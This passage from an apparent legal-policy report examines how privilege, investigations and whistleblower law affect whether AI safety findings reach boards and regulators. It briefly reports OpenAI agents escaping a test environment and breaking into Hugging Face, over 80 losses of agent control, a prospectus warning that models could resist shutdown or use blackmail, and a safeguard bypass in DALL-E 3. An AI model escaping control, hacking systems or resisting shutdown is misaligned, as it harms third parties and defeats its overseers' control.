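The consequences for Amazon were mild. In June 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington gave the FTC 90 more days to gather evidence, awarded it the legal costs of doing so, and restricted Amazon's use of the documents it had produced late. In July, Judge Chun added only a formal reprimand and a warning that similar conduct might bring harsher consequences.

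Apple's dispute with Epic followed a similar course. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later heard the Meta and OpenAI trials, ordered Apple to let app developers steer users to other ways of paying. Epic complained in 2024 that Apple was disobeying, and that May the court ordered Apple to produce all its internal documents about complying with the 2021 order. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Apple produced 95,000 documents and withheld 57,000 as privileged, more than a third of the total. Apple withdrew 42 per cent of its privilege claims after a magistrate judge objected, according to Best Law Firms' *General Counsel Warn Apple Ruling Threatens Attorney-Client Privilege*.

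Gonzalez Rogers found in April 2025 that Apple had used privilege claims to delay the case and obscure how it made its decisions. According to Epic's law firm, Cravath, she ordered Apple to pay the full cost of the special masters' review and Epic's legal fees on the issue. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld her contempt finding against Apple and held that she had properly considered material Apple called privileged.

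Apple now faces a similar complaint from credit unions and other plaintiffs, who say it withheld more than 40,000 documents on the basis of a late and inadequate log (*Order Regarding 11/25/25 Joint Discovery Letter re Apple's Privilege Designations*, 2026). The table shows how long different stages took in these three cases.

| Stage | Case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the lawsuit to most of the privilege log | FTC v. Amazon | 14 months |
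| From the first request to recheck the log to the last documents | FTC v. Amazon | 16 months |
| From the privilege log to a court order about it | Credit unions v. Apple | Nearly 6 months |
| From the order to produce documents to rulings on single log entries | Epic v. Apple | 12 months |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was still ruling on individual entries in May 2025, after Gonzalez Rogers had decided the main question. In an order of 16 May, the court considered whether Apple could black out one message that passed on a person's opinion.

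A judge's private review can be quicker when there are few documents. It can also prompt a company to drop a privilege claim before the judge reads the document. In an earlier order in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com Inc*, about documents on a May 2021 meeting of the Prime team, the judge did not have to review one disputed item because Amazon had already dropped its claim.

These are large cases with determined opponents, so they can't show how often companies claim too much privilege, and none of them concerns safety. But an AI developer's staff could copy a lawyer into every discussion of a failed evaluation as easily as Amazon's staff did with accidental sign-ups, and an outsider reading the privilege log would see only that a lawyer was on the thread. The delay would also do more damage, because Amazon was still running Prime when the FTC got its documents, whereas an AI developer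 would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

### The FTC and California turn to AI companies

The lawyers in the breach study thought many requests from the FTC were not worth answering. A civil investigative demand is harder to ignore because the agency can ask a court to enforce it. In October 2026 the FTC sent such demands to Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation, opened that summer, into possible consumer protection violations. The agency is seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and plans to subpoena other organisations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

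The later subpoenas could matter a lot if they reach outside evaluators. If an evaluator tested a model under an ordinary contract, its results are not privileged, and it has less reason than the developer to resist a subpoena. If the developer's lawyers hired the evaluator to help them give legal advice, the developer could still object that the results are privileged.

In the Amazon investigation, the FTC received the last of the wrongly withheld documents four years and two months after the investigation began. At that pace, the FTC would finish collecting the AI companies' documents in autumn 2030.

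California acted faster. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued on 16 November, claiming that the company had misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance. He wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on the claims.

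The complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office it lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts losses of control that OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta then described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents".

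A lawyer advising another developer will notice what happened to that number. It was never privileged, and the state could have demanded it, but a company that waits for a precise question gives its opponent less to use against it. Withholding information also carries a legal risk. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta already alleges the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been open about them. A hidden list of 80 incidents would have strengthened that claim considerably. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports about the incident, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

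Neither the FTC's demands nor California's lawsuit appears to have led to a public dispute over privileged material yet, though the lawsuit is more likely to. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. To prove this, the state will want to know which employees saw those signs, whom they told and what happened next. Logs of the agents' actions should not be privileged, but OpenAI could claim privilege over any reports of those signs to its legal department and over communications in any inquiry that lawyers ran after the attack.

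### The Justice Department's memo on AI records

On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a nine-page memo on how to judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI (Department of Justice, 2026). The department issued the memo with its Super Intelligence Task Force. It set up the task force in October to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

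The memo tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of how its people used AI, including any instructions and warnings they gave, and of what the AI did. According to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026), the suggested questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began. Prosecutors should also consider whether it was reasonable to choose "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the AI provider does not store prompts and outputs.

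The memo creates no new legal obligations and doesn't require any particular method of keeping records. Under the memo, unexpected behaviour by an AI system is not in itself a crime. The memo matters because prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges. A company that detects a problem early enough to fix and report it has strong evidence that its programme worked, according to the passages quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026).

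Neither the department's announcement nor Smalley's article mentions privilege. The memo supplements the department's existing rules for prosecuting companies, so a company can presumably still withhold legal advice and earn credit for disclosing the facts.

Even so, the question about warnings is awkward for a company whose lawyers prefer phone calls to written reports. Suppose prosecutors were investigating the company in the weapons-test case for defrauding its customers. The researcher's email to her manager would show when the company learned that the score was wrong. If she had phoned the legal department instead, the only record of her warning might be a lawyer's note. The company could keep the note private, but then it could not use the note to get credit for acting on her warning. For that, it would have to waive privilege over the note or have an ordinary record of her report and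 the company's response.

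## Can an employee take a finding outside once lawyers are involved?

Prosecutors and regulators can ask about a warning only if they know about it, and the employee who gave it is the person most likely to tell them. She can usually still do so after the company's lawyers get involved. She may report to the authorities what she saw, measured or did herself, but not what she told the lawyers or what they told her. Whether the law will protect her job if she reports is less certain, and depends partly on her role and on whether the danger she found involves breaking a law.

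### What she knows and how she learned it

In the invented weapons-test case, the researcher found the 62 completions by reading the test log. She can tell an official about them even if the general counsel has since asked her for a memo, as long as she leaves out the memo and the questions outside counsel asked her. The same distinction between facts and communications with lawyers came up in court over Jason Sattizahn's testimony about Meta's lawyers.

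A colleague who first heard the figure of 62 from an outside lawyer during an interview is in a weaker position. On the broader reading of *Upjohn*, the figure is not privileged, no matter how he learned it. But if he disclosed it outside the company, he would be risking his job on an unsettled point of law, and he would get little help from the whistleblower rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

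### The securities whistleblower rules

The SEC pays awards to people whose original information leads to a successful enforcement case. The award rules matter to an AI developer's staff only if a finding points to a possible securities violation, such as using a test score that managers knew was false to sell shares. eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions* requires the information to come from the person's own knowledge or analysis and excludes information learned in certain ways. The table applies the rule to the weapons test.

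| Person | How they learned the score | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Read the test log | Yes |
| Colleague | Heard it from outside counsel in an interview | No, unless a lawyer would be allowed to disclose it |
| Outside expert | Reran the test to help counsel advise the company | Probably not, unless a lawyer would be allowed to disclose it |
| Compliance officer | Received the researcher's complaint | Not until an exception applies |
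| Director | Heard of the alleged misreporting from a manager | Not until an exception applies |

The compliance officer and the director have three exceptions, none of them for danger to the public. They can use the information if they reasonably believe that telling the SEC is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or if they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation. They can also use it 120 days after giving it to the audit committee, the chief legal or compliance officer, or their supervisor. If those people already knew, the 120 days run from when the compliance officer or director received the information.

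None of these exceptions helps the colleague or the outside expert. Lawyers need to be able to trust the people who help them, but the expert may understand the flaw better than anyone else, and she would have been freer to report it if managers had hired her for ordinary testing. A company that moves its tests under counsel's direction to gain privilege also reduces the number of people who can take the results to the SEC.

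FindLaw's *§ 17.240.21F–2 Whistleblower status, award eligibility, confidentiality, and retaliation protections* states that protection from retaliation does not depend on meeting the award conditions. A compliance officer who goes to the SEC after ten days may get no money, but she does not lose her protection by going too early.

The SEC also forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting its staff about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. eCFR's *§ 240.21F-17 Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* exempts agreements covering privileged communications or information from a client's legal representation. A company could therefore enforce the outside expert's confidentiality agreement, but not the compliance officer's if the officer had learned of the score outside any privileged communication.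 Once an employee has contacted the SEC, its staff can talk to her without the consent of the company's lawyers.

KBR was the first company the SEC charged under this ban over the wording of its confidentiality agreements. The D.C. Circuit had protected the defence contractor's investigation files the year before. KBR had made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could be dismissed for discussing the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. The SEC (2015) knew of no case in which KBR had stopped someone from coming forward, but it considered the wording itself a deterrent. KBR paid $130,000 without admitting or denying the charges, and added a line saying employees could report to federal agencies without approval.

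Under the KBR case, a lawyer can begin an interview by asking an employee to keep their conversation confidential, as a standard Upjohn warning does, but she can't require him to get permission before reporting the underlying facts to the SEC. The penalty was small for a company of KBR's size, so the ruling probably matters more as a warning to lawyers who draft confidentiality forms.

Employees who report inside the company first can keep their priority for an SEC award. If the researcher uses the company's whistleblowing, legal or compliance procedures and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her information as having arrived on the date of her internal report. She can also get credit for violations that the company finds and reports because of her complaint. A call to the legal department might count as using those procedures, but an email to her manager might not. She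 has to prove when she made the report, so it would be wise to make it in writing.

### What California's AI law adds

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but a dangerous model may be legal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After press coverage, OpenAI let him keep the shares and dropped such terms from its standard exit agreements.

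SB 53, California's frontier AI law, fills part of the gap. Since January 2026 it has barred developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nothing illegal is involved. It also protects reports that a developer has broken the law's own rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and false statements. The employee needs "reasonable cause" to believe that the information shows such a danger or breach, so she can be wrong and still be protected. In the text published by FindLaw, the list of people she can report to includes the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, and another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem, but not journalists or outside safety researchers.

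Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, argues that this probably includes most staff whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to a small team. Contractors, whom developers often use for adversarial testing, are not covered, and neither are outside firms that evaluate models. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, but only to report a violation of law.

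The general law also has an exception that SB 53's employee section lacks. Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021) shows that the general law does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches lawyer-client confidentiality, or from enforcing its rules on trade secrets. An engineer outside the safety team who reported a false test score could therefore lose protection by describing the model's secret design. Employees covered by SB 53 would still be rash to treat the lack of an exception as permission to pass on legal advice, since SB 53 probably leaves privilege intact.

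The researcher in the weapons-test case tests models for dangerous capabilities, so she is very likely covered. She might struggle to prove danger, because the company could argue that 31 per cent on a test does not show the catastrophic risk that SB 53 requires. She would do better to report that the company had released the model without the safeguards its published framework required, or had repeated the figure of 22 after her email. Either act would probably break the law, and she could show it from the log and the release report without mentioning anything a lawyer said.

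The attorney general could act on such a breach, but LawAI points out that he has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger that breaks no law, and that no federal agency has established jurisdiction over such risks. The law could therefore fully protect an employee who reports a danger to an office that can do little about it.

### The internal channel

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The standard for these reports is lower, since an employee need only believe in good faith that the information indicates a danger or a breach. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

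This is the most direct legal route from a tester to the board of a large AI developer. A covered employee can start the process herself, whereas at General Motors problems had to wait for engineers or lawyers to decide they were serious enough to pass on.

The company's lawyers may still run the investigation that follows, but privilege does not justify leaving the board out. The monthly update to the employee could more easily become a formality. The law requires it to report the investigation's status and the company's actions, but not the investigation's findings, so a lawyer could write "the review is continuing" every month and keep the substance privileged. An employee who kept receiving that message would have to decide whether to go to the attorney general.

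OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, found that the policy doesn't rule out using privilege to shield investigations from discovery, and doesn't clearly separate the process from the legal department, human resources and executives (AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*). In August 2024, OpenAI was asked how many reports to its anonymous hotline had reached the board, in a letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2024). SB 53 now requires the company to share reports made through its covered-employee channel, but not to publish the number.

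The two standards of belief also mean that an employee can use the anonymous channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if her employer retaliates. Suppose she reports a hunch in good faith and her manager works out who she is, which may not be hard in a team of five. LawAI notes that she has no retaliation claim unless she also had reasonable cause for her belief.

If she does have a claim, she need only show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask a court to block the dismissal while the case continues, and can recover her legal fees if she wins. The state's penalty for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, so the main deterrent is the threat of a lawsuit.

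### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend similar protection nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with support from both parties on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to its health, education and labour committee. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block by objecting. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

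Unlike SB 53, the bill covers contractors and former employees. It would protect reports of security weaknesses, breaches of federal law and a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger, even if the danger is not illegal. According to AIWI, it would also provide double back pay and let whistleblowers sue in federal court instead of going to private arbitration, which keeps disputes out of public view.

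In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft that also included whistleblower protections but would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.

### A Microsoft engineer and an xAI engineer

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found in late 2023 that he could get around the safeguards in DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. He posted an open letter urging OpenAI to withdraw the model, then took the letter down after Microsoft's legal department, by his account, demanded that he do so. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board about Copilot Designer, a Microsoft product built on DALL-E 3, which he said produced violent and sexual images. Microsoft replied that it had robust internal channels for such concerns. OpenAI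 said the technique he reported did not bypass its safety systems.

Jones had found the problem by using the product himself, so he could describe it to the regulator without repeating anything a lawyer had told him. The legal department's demand was about a public post, which a company has more power to restrict than a report to an authority. He also sent the board his own account instead of relying on managers or lawyers to pass it on.

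Devin Kim's allegations, if true, show how a finding can stall without any privileged inquiry. Kim joined Elon Musk's company xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court. He alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing but that xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba rejected it. He also alleges that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the companies did not immediately respond to the lawsuit.

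SB 53 was not yet in force when Kim lost his job, and California's general law protects reports of lawbreaking, so he has to present his safety concern as a legal one. That may be why he alleges in his complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that the company would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. Under SB 53, a covered employee who gave the same warning today could rely on the danger alone, if it was specific and grave enough.

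### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began investigating the leak within weeks. Its global security investigations team questioned several employees, including the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. The team saw that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to an outside safety researcher. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article.

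Balesni said the investigators had named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt had been chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and had helped the evaluator METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR on that investigation. Balesni said he had permission to discuss a proposal on monitoring AI reasoning with Greenblatt. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and the three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

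OpenAI said on 9 October that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. It said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but did not say what the breach was (Financial Express). Balesni and Korbak said the company had cited their disappearing messages. OpenAI replied that it had not approved Signal for work, but that this was not the only reason for their dismissal. Wang said she was told she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it, and that she had reported opening a sensitive email by mistake. A spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its reason for dismissing her unclear.

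The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. OpenAI calls the inquiry an internal investigation, and it is not publicly known whether lawyers directed it or the company considers it privileged. Outsiders can't check either account, though OpenAI may have a good reason for its silence, since employers rarely publish evidence about individual staff and the suspected leak concerned one of its most valuable secrets.

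In their letter to OpenAI's directors and safety committees, the three asked the company to honour its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and support open discussion with outside researchers. The newsletter thezvi reports that they also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. OpenAI told staff that it "strongly agreed" with the recommendations and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

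There is no sign that the dismissals kept the researchers' concerns from the board. Balesni says he had already discussed his proposal with a director and a senior executive. The greater risk is that others will now keep quiet. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise safety concerns or speak to outsiders. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable whoever is right about the dismissals, because staff still don't know exactly what the three did wrong.

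SB 53 would only partly protect employees in this position. Conversations with Greenblatt would not count as protected reports, because he was neither an authority nor a manager. Warnings to OpenAI's managers could count, but a worry that future designs might be harder to monitor may be too general to show a specific and substantial danger.

### Investigating the finding or the person

OpenAI's inquiry was about a leak and the people suspected of it. To investigate a safety finding, investigators have to determine whether it is correct and what the company should do about it, which requires test logs, code and people who understand the model. If they are investigating the person who raised the finding, they look at her messages, her devices and who had access to what, to see whether she followed company rules. That kind of inquiry can be thorough and fair and still produce no information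 about the model.

If the company in the weapons-test case learned that the researcher had sent the log to her personal email account, its security team could investigate, correctly conclude that she had broken the rules, and dismiss her. Her dismissal would not change the fact that the model had completed 62 tasks. If she was the only person pressing for a correction, no one would be left to press for it, and the directors might hear only that the security team had dealt with a case of misconduct.

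A company can avoid this by having different people investigate the finding and the employee's conduct, and by having those investigating the finding report to the board whatever happens to the employee. SB 53 supports that approach because the monthly updates must cover the investigation "of the disclosure", and an inquiry into the employee's conduct alone would not meet that requirement.

The company also has reason to be careful about privilege because it must prove that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. To do so, it would probably want to use the results of its inquiry into her conduct. If lawyers had run that inquiry, a court would be unlikely to let the company cite the conclusions while withholding the work behind them, as Maxim found in *Ryan v. Gifford*. The company would then have to choose between keeping the file private and using it to defend the dismissal.

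## Why does the risk differ with a firm's legal exposure and staff turnover?

How much a company wants to keep its investigation files private depends partly on its legal exposure, meaning the lawsuits, investigations and disclosure duties it faces or expects. Staff turnover also matters, because if lawyers keep a finding out of writing, the company loses it when the people who remember it leave.

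The closest research does not measure how legal exposure or staff turnover affects the risk. The interview study of data breaches did not compare companies by how many lawsuits they faced or how quickly their staff left. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note that outside checks on whether AI developers follow their own safety policies may cost too much for smaller developers, and that employees sometimes tell a reviewer things they have not told senior management. But they do not test whether heavily sued companies, or companies with high turnover, lose more findings. Any claim about either effect is an inference from court rulings, interviews and staffing data.

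### Lawsuits and disclosure duties have opposite effects

A company that expects lawsuits gains more from privilege. Several lawyers in the breach study avoided written reports when a client was likely to be sued. Privilege is also easier to get when lawsuits are expected. FirstEnergy, which already faced subpoenas, was able to keep its files private, but Rutter's, which only suspected a breach, was not. A developer with several injury suits pending therefore has a stronger motive than one nobody has sued to put a safety review under its lawyers, and a better chance of keeping that review privileged.

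Disclosure duties lower the risk that privilege will keep safety findings from boards and regulators. A regulated company must report certain events, a listed company must not mislead its investors, and a company under investigation must eventually hand over its unprivileged documents. Each duty lets someone outside the company compare its current statements with its earlier ones. The company also needs unprivileged records to show that it complied, since it usually can't rely on a privileged file without giving up the privilege.

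Once an authority opens an investigation, the company has to preserve what its staff have already written, so old findings become harder to lose. But staff also know that anything they write afterward may end up in court. Some OpenAI employees reportedly stayed out of a Slack discussion about the fusion company Helion for that reason.

Greater legal exposure may make outsiders more likely to learn that something went wrong but less likely to learn why. Suppose the company in the weapons-test case is publicly listed and three customers have already sued it over injuries. Its trial lawyers would want the explanation of the faulty script kept in privileged memos, because a frank engineering report could help all three customers. Its securities lawyers would want the score corrected from 22 to 62 before the next quarterly report, because repeating 22 could mislead investors. The company could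 satisfy both groups by publishing the corrected score in one sentence and keeping the explanation privileged.

Safety findings can fail to reach boards and regulators whether a firm's legal exposure is low or high. A private developer with no lawsuits has less reason to involve lawyers, so its engineers may write a full and frank report. But if managers ignore it, there may be no investor or official with a right to see it. General Motors had public shareholders, a safety regulator and a steady stream of lawsuits, yet its board did not hear about the faulty ignition switch for more than a decade.

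### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised more than $107 billion from the offering and related private sales, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). It now has a listed company's duties to investors, and its securities lawyers are subject to the federal rule on reporting violations to higher levels of the company.

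Anthropic has already given investors some safety information. Nearly a third of its 335-page prospectus, the document it filed to sell shares, describes risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It warned that its models could resist being shut down or use blackmail to keep running. It also cited its recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts on its own, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

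These warnings are mostly general. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter thezvi criticizes the company for mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating control of its models as a fairly ordinary problem. Investors also can't learn from a long list of possible dangers which tests a model has failed. If Anthropic presents a danger as hypothetical after it has come true, the company runs the same legal risk as Alphabet did with its Google+ bug.

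The listing also meant that shareholders could sue Anthropic if a hidden test result became public and the share price fell. Anthropic had already acknowledged in its prospectus that people could sue it over harm from its models and that its insurance might be inadequate. Shareholders cannot outvote the founders, who collectively control a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, according to thezvi. A lawsuit may be one of the few ways shareholders can force the company to reveal more than it has published.

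### What a company loses when staff leave

When an employee who made a safety finding leaves, the company loses her first-hand knowledge and perhaps the only person pressing for a fix. The test log may survive, but her successor has to know there is a reason to read it.

Rapid growth causes a similar problem even when few people leave. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Zeki Data found that research and engineering staff had grown by about 152 per cent a year at Anthropic, 97 per cent at OpenAI and 27 per cent at Google DeepMind. At those rates, even if nobody left, the people present at the start of a two-year period would make up only 16 per cent of these staff at Anthropic by the end, 26 per cent at OpenAI and 62 per cent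 at DeepMind. Most engineers at a fast-growing lab were not there when an older test failed, so they depend on what their predecessors wrote down.

People who leave also become witnesses the company doesn't control. Former directors and executives supplied much of the testimony about how OpenAI's old board was kept informed, and a former Meta researcher was prepared to describe lawyers' changes to his findings. Two former xAI employees told The Verge about weak safety standards there, and one said there was "zero safety whatsoever", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Musk attributed some of the xAI departures to a reorganisation.

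Former employees vary in their value as witnesses, since a departure can attract a lot of attention without revealing any finding. The two former xAI employees were anonymous and described the company's general attitude, not a particular test result. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote when he resigned in February 2026 that "the world is in peril", but he did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

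Former employees may also have reasons to keep quiet. Many join competitors, which have little interest in publicising a flaw that their own models may share. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25 per cent joined Anthropic, 21 per cent Meta and 14 per cent OpenAI. California's SB 53 does not cover former employees, and they can no longer check their memories against their old company's logs.

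Restricting what researchers can publish may encourage them to leave. DeepMind introduced a tougher review process and a six-month embargo on some papers. The Financial Times reported that this made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in the company's products. Nolan reports that DeepMind began losing ground in recruitment at about the same time. However, current and former staff also mentioned rivals' pay offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, so the effect of the publication rules is uncertain.

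### How likely is it that someone still knows?

A simple calculation compares the effect of turnover with the effect of telling fewer people. Suppose *n* employees know about a finding and each has a probability *a* of leaving in any given year. The chance that a particular employee is still there after *t* years is (1 − *a*)^*t*. The chance that at least one of them is still there is:

1 − (1 − (1 − *a*)^*t*)^*n*

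The table gives the results after two years.

| Employees who know | 10 per cent leave each year | 35 per cent leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Three | 99 per cent | 81 per cent |

At the company with low turnover, cutting the number of people who know from three to one reduces the chance from 99 to 81 per cent. Raising turnover from 10 to 35 per cent while three people know has the same effect. A company that retains its staff well can therefore lose much of that benefit if its lawyers confine a finding to one engineer.

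The higher turnover rate is well above the available company averages. The investment firm SignalFire (2025) published two-year retention rates of 80 per cent for Anthropic, 78 per cent for DeepMind, 67 per cent for OpenAI and 64 per cent for Meta. Meta's rate is equivalent to losing about 20 per cent of a group each year. If three people knew about a finding, the chance that at least one would still be there after two years would be 99 per cent at Anthropic and 95 per cent at Meta, compared with 80 and 64 per cent if only one person knew. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that these rates are for employees hired between 2021 and early 2023, so they may not apply to safety teams or the job market in 2026.

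The formula assumes that people leave independently of one another, but colleagues often don't. The Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic in June 2026, and two researchers who had worked with him on the protein-structure system AlphaFold soon followed. SpaceX's AI group laid off around 60 people who worked on its image and video generator within about a week, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers together.

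If three colleagues always left together, they would preserve a finding no better than one person would. If each instead had a 10 per cent chance of leaving each year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one remained after two years would be 99 per cent. Adding a 10 per cent yearly chance of losing the whole team would lower that to 80 per cent.

Even these figures may be too optimistic. An employee whose warning goes unanswered may be more likely than her colleagues to resign. Those who stay may change jobs within the company or give up on the problem, so even employees who remember the finding may not pursue it.

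### Can the company's lawyers speak privately with former employees?

If the researcher in the weapons-test case has left the company, its lawyers may still need to ask her what she found. The Supreme Court did not decide in *Upjohn* whether privilege would cover that conversation. Federal courts usually protect it in part, but Washington State's courts generally do not.

The leading federal ruling on privilege and former employees is *Peralta v. Cendant Corp.*, decided in Connecticut in 1999. Cendant's lawyer spoke with Randi Klaber, a former supervisor at the company, before the opposing side questioned her under oath in an employment discrimination case. They talked again during a break, when Klaber asked how to handle a line of questioning. Judge Arterton held that privilege covered the lawyer's questions about what Klaber knew or did in her job, even though she had left the company.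 It did not cover advice on how to answer, or facts about the case that she learned from the lawyer, such as other witnesses' testimony. Arterton was concerned that such information could lead a witness to adjust her account. The lawyer's opinions and legal theories could still have work-product protection.

A federal court in Texas adopted the same approach in 2023. McGuireWoods' *Northern District of Texas Protects Communications With Former Employees* calls it the majority view.

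The Washington Supreme Court took a stricter line in *Newman v. Highland School District No. 203*, a case about a high-school football player who suffered a permanent brain injury. The school district's lawyer had interviewed former coaches, and the player's family wanted to know what they had discussed. Stephens (2016), writing for a five-to-four majority, held that the privilege does not cover conversations that take place after the job ends. The majority reasoned that a former employee no longer owes the employer loyalty or obedience, so for this purpose she is like any other witness. The dissenting justices would have protected questions about what the coaches knew and did while employed, much as Arterton had.

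| Conversation with the company's lawyer | *Peralta* | *Newman* |
|---|---|---|
| About the test, while the researcher still works there | Privileged | Privileged |
| About what she saw at work, after she has left | Privileged | Not privileged |
| About what other witnesses said, after she has left | Not privileged | Not privileged |

Stephens's rule is easier to apply because everyone knows when a job ended. But it could discourage a company's lawyers from asking a former employee about a problem, since an opponent could demand to know what she told them. If she alone understood the faulty script, the company might never learn how it worked. The federal approach avoids that difficulty and still lets an opponent find out whether the lawyer coached her.

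The law is less clear in California, where many AI developers are based. Courts there protect some conversations with former employees about their old work when the company needs legal advice. According to Mondaq, this protection is narrower than for current staff. In one case it mentions, a federal judge applying California law refused to extend privilege to a lawyer's fact-gathering interviews.

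None of these rules keeps the score of 62 secret. The customer's lawyers can ask the researcher about it wherever she now works, and her former employer may not be able to stop them from contacting her. In *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, a federal court refused to bar a plaintiff's lawyer from interviewing Yorktowne's former human relations manager about a dismissal.

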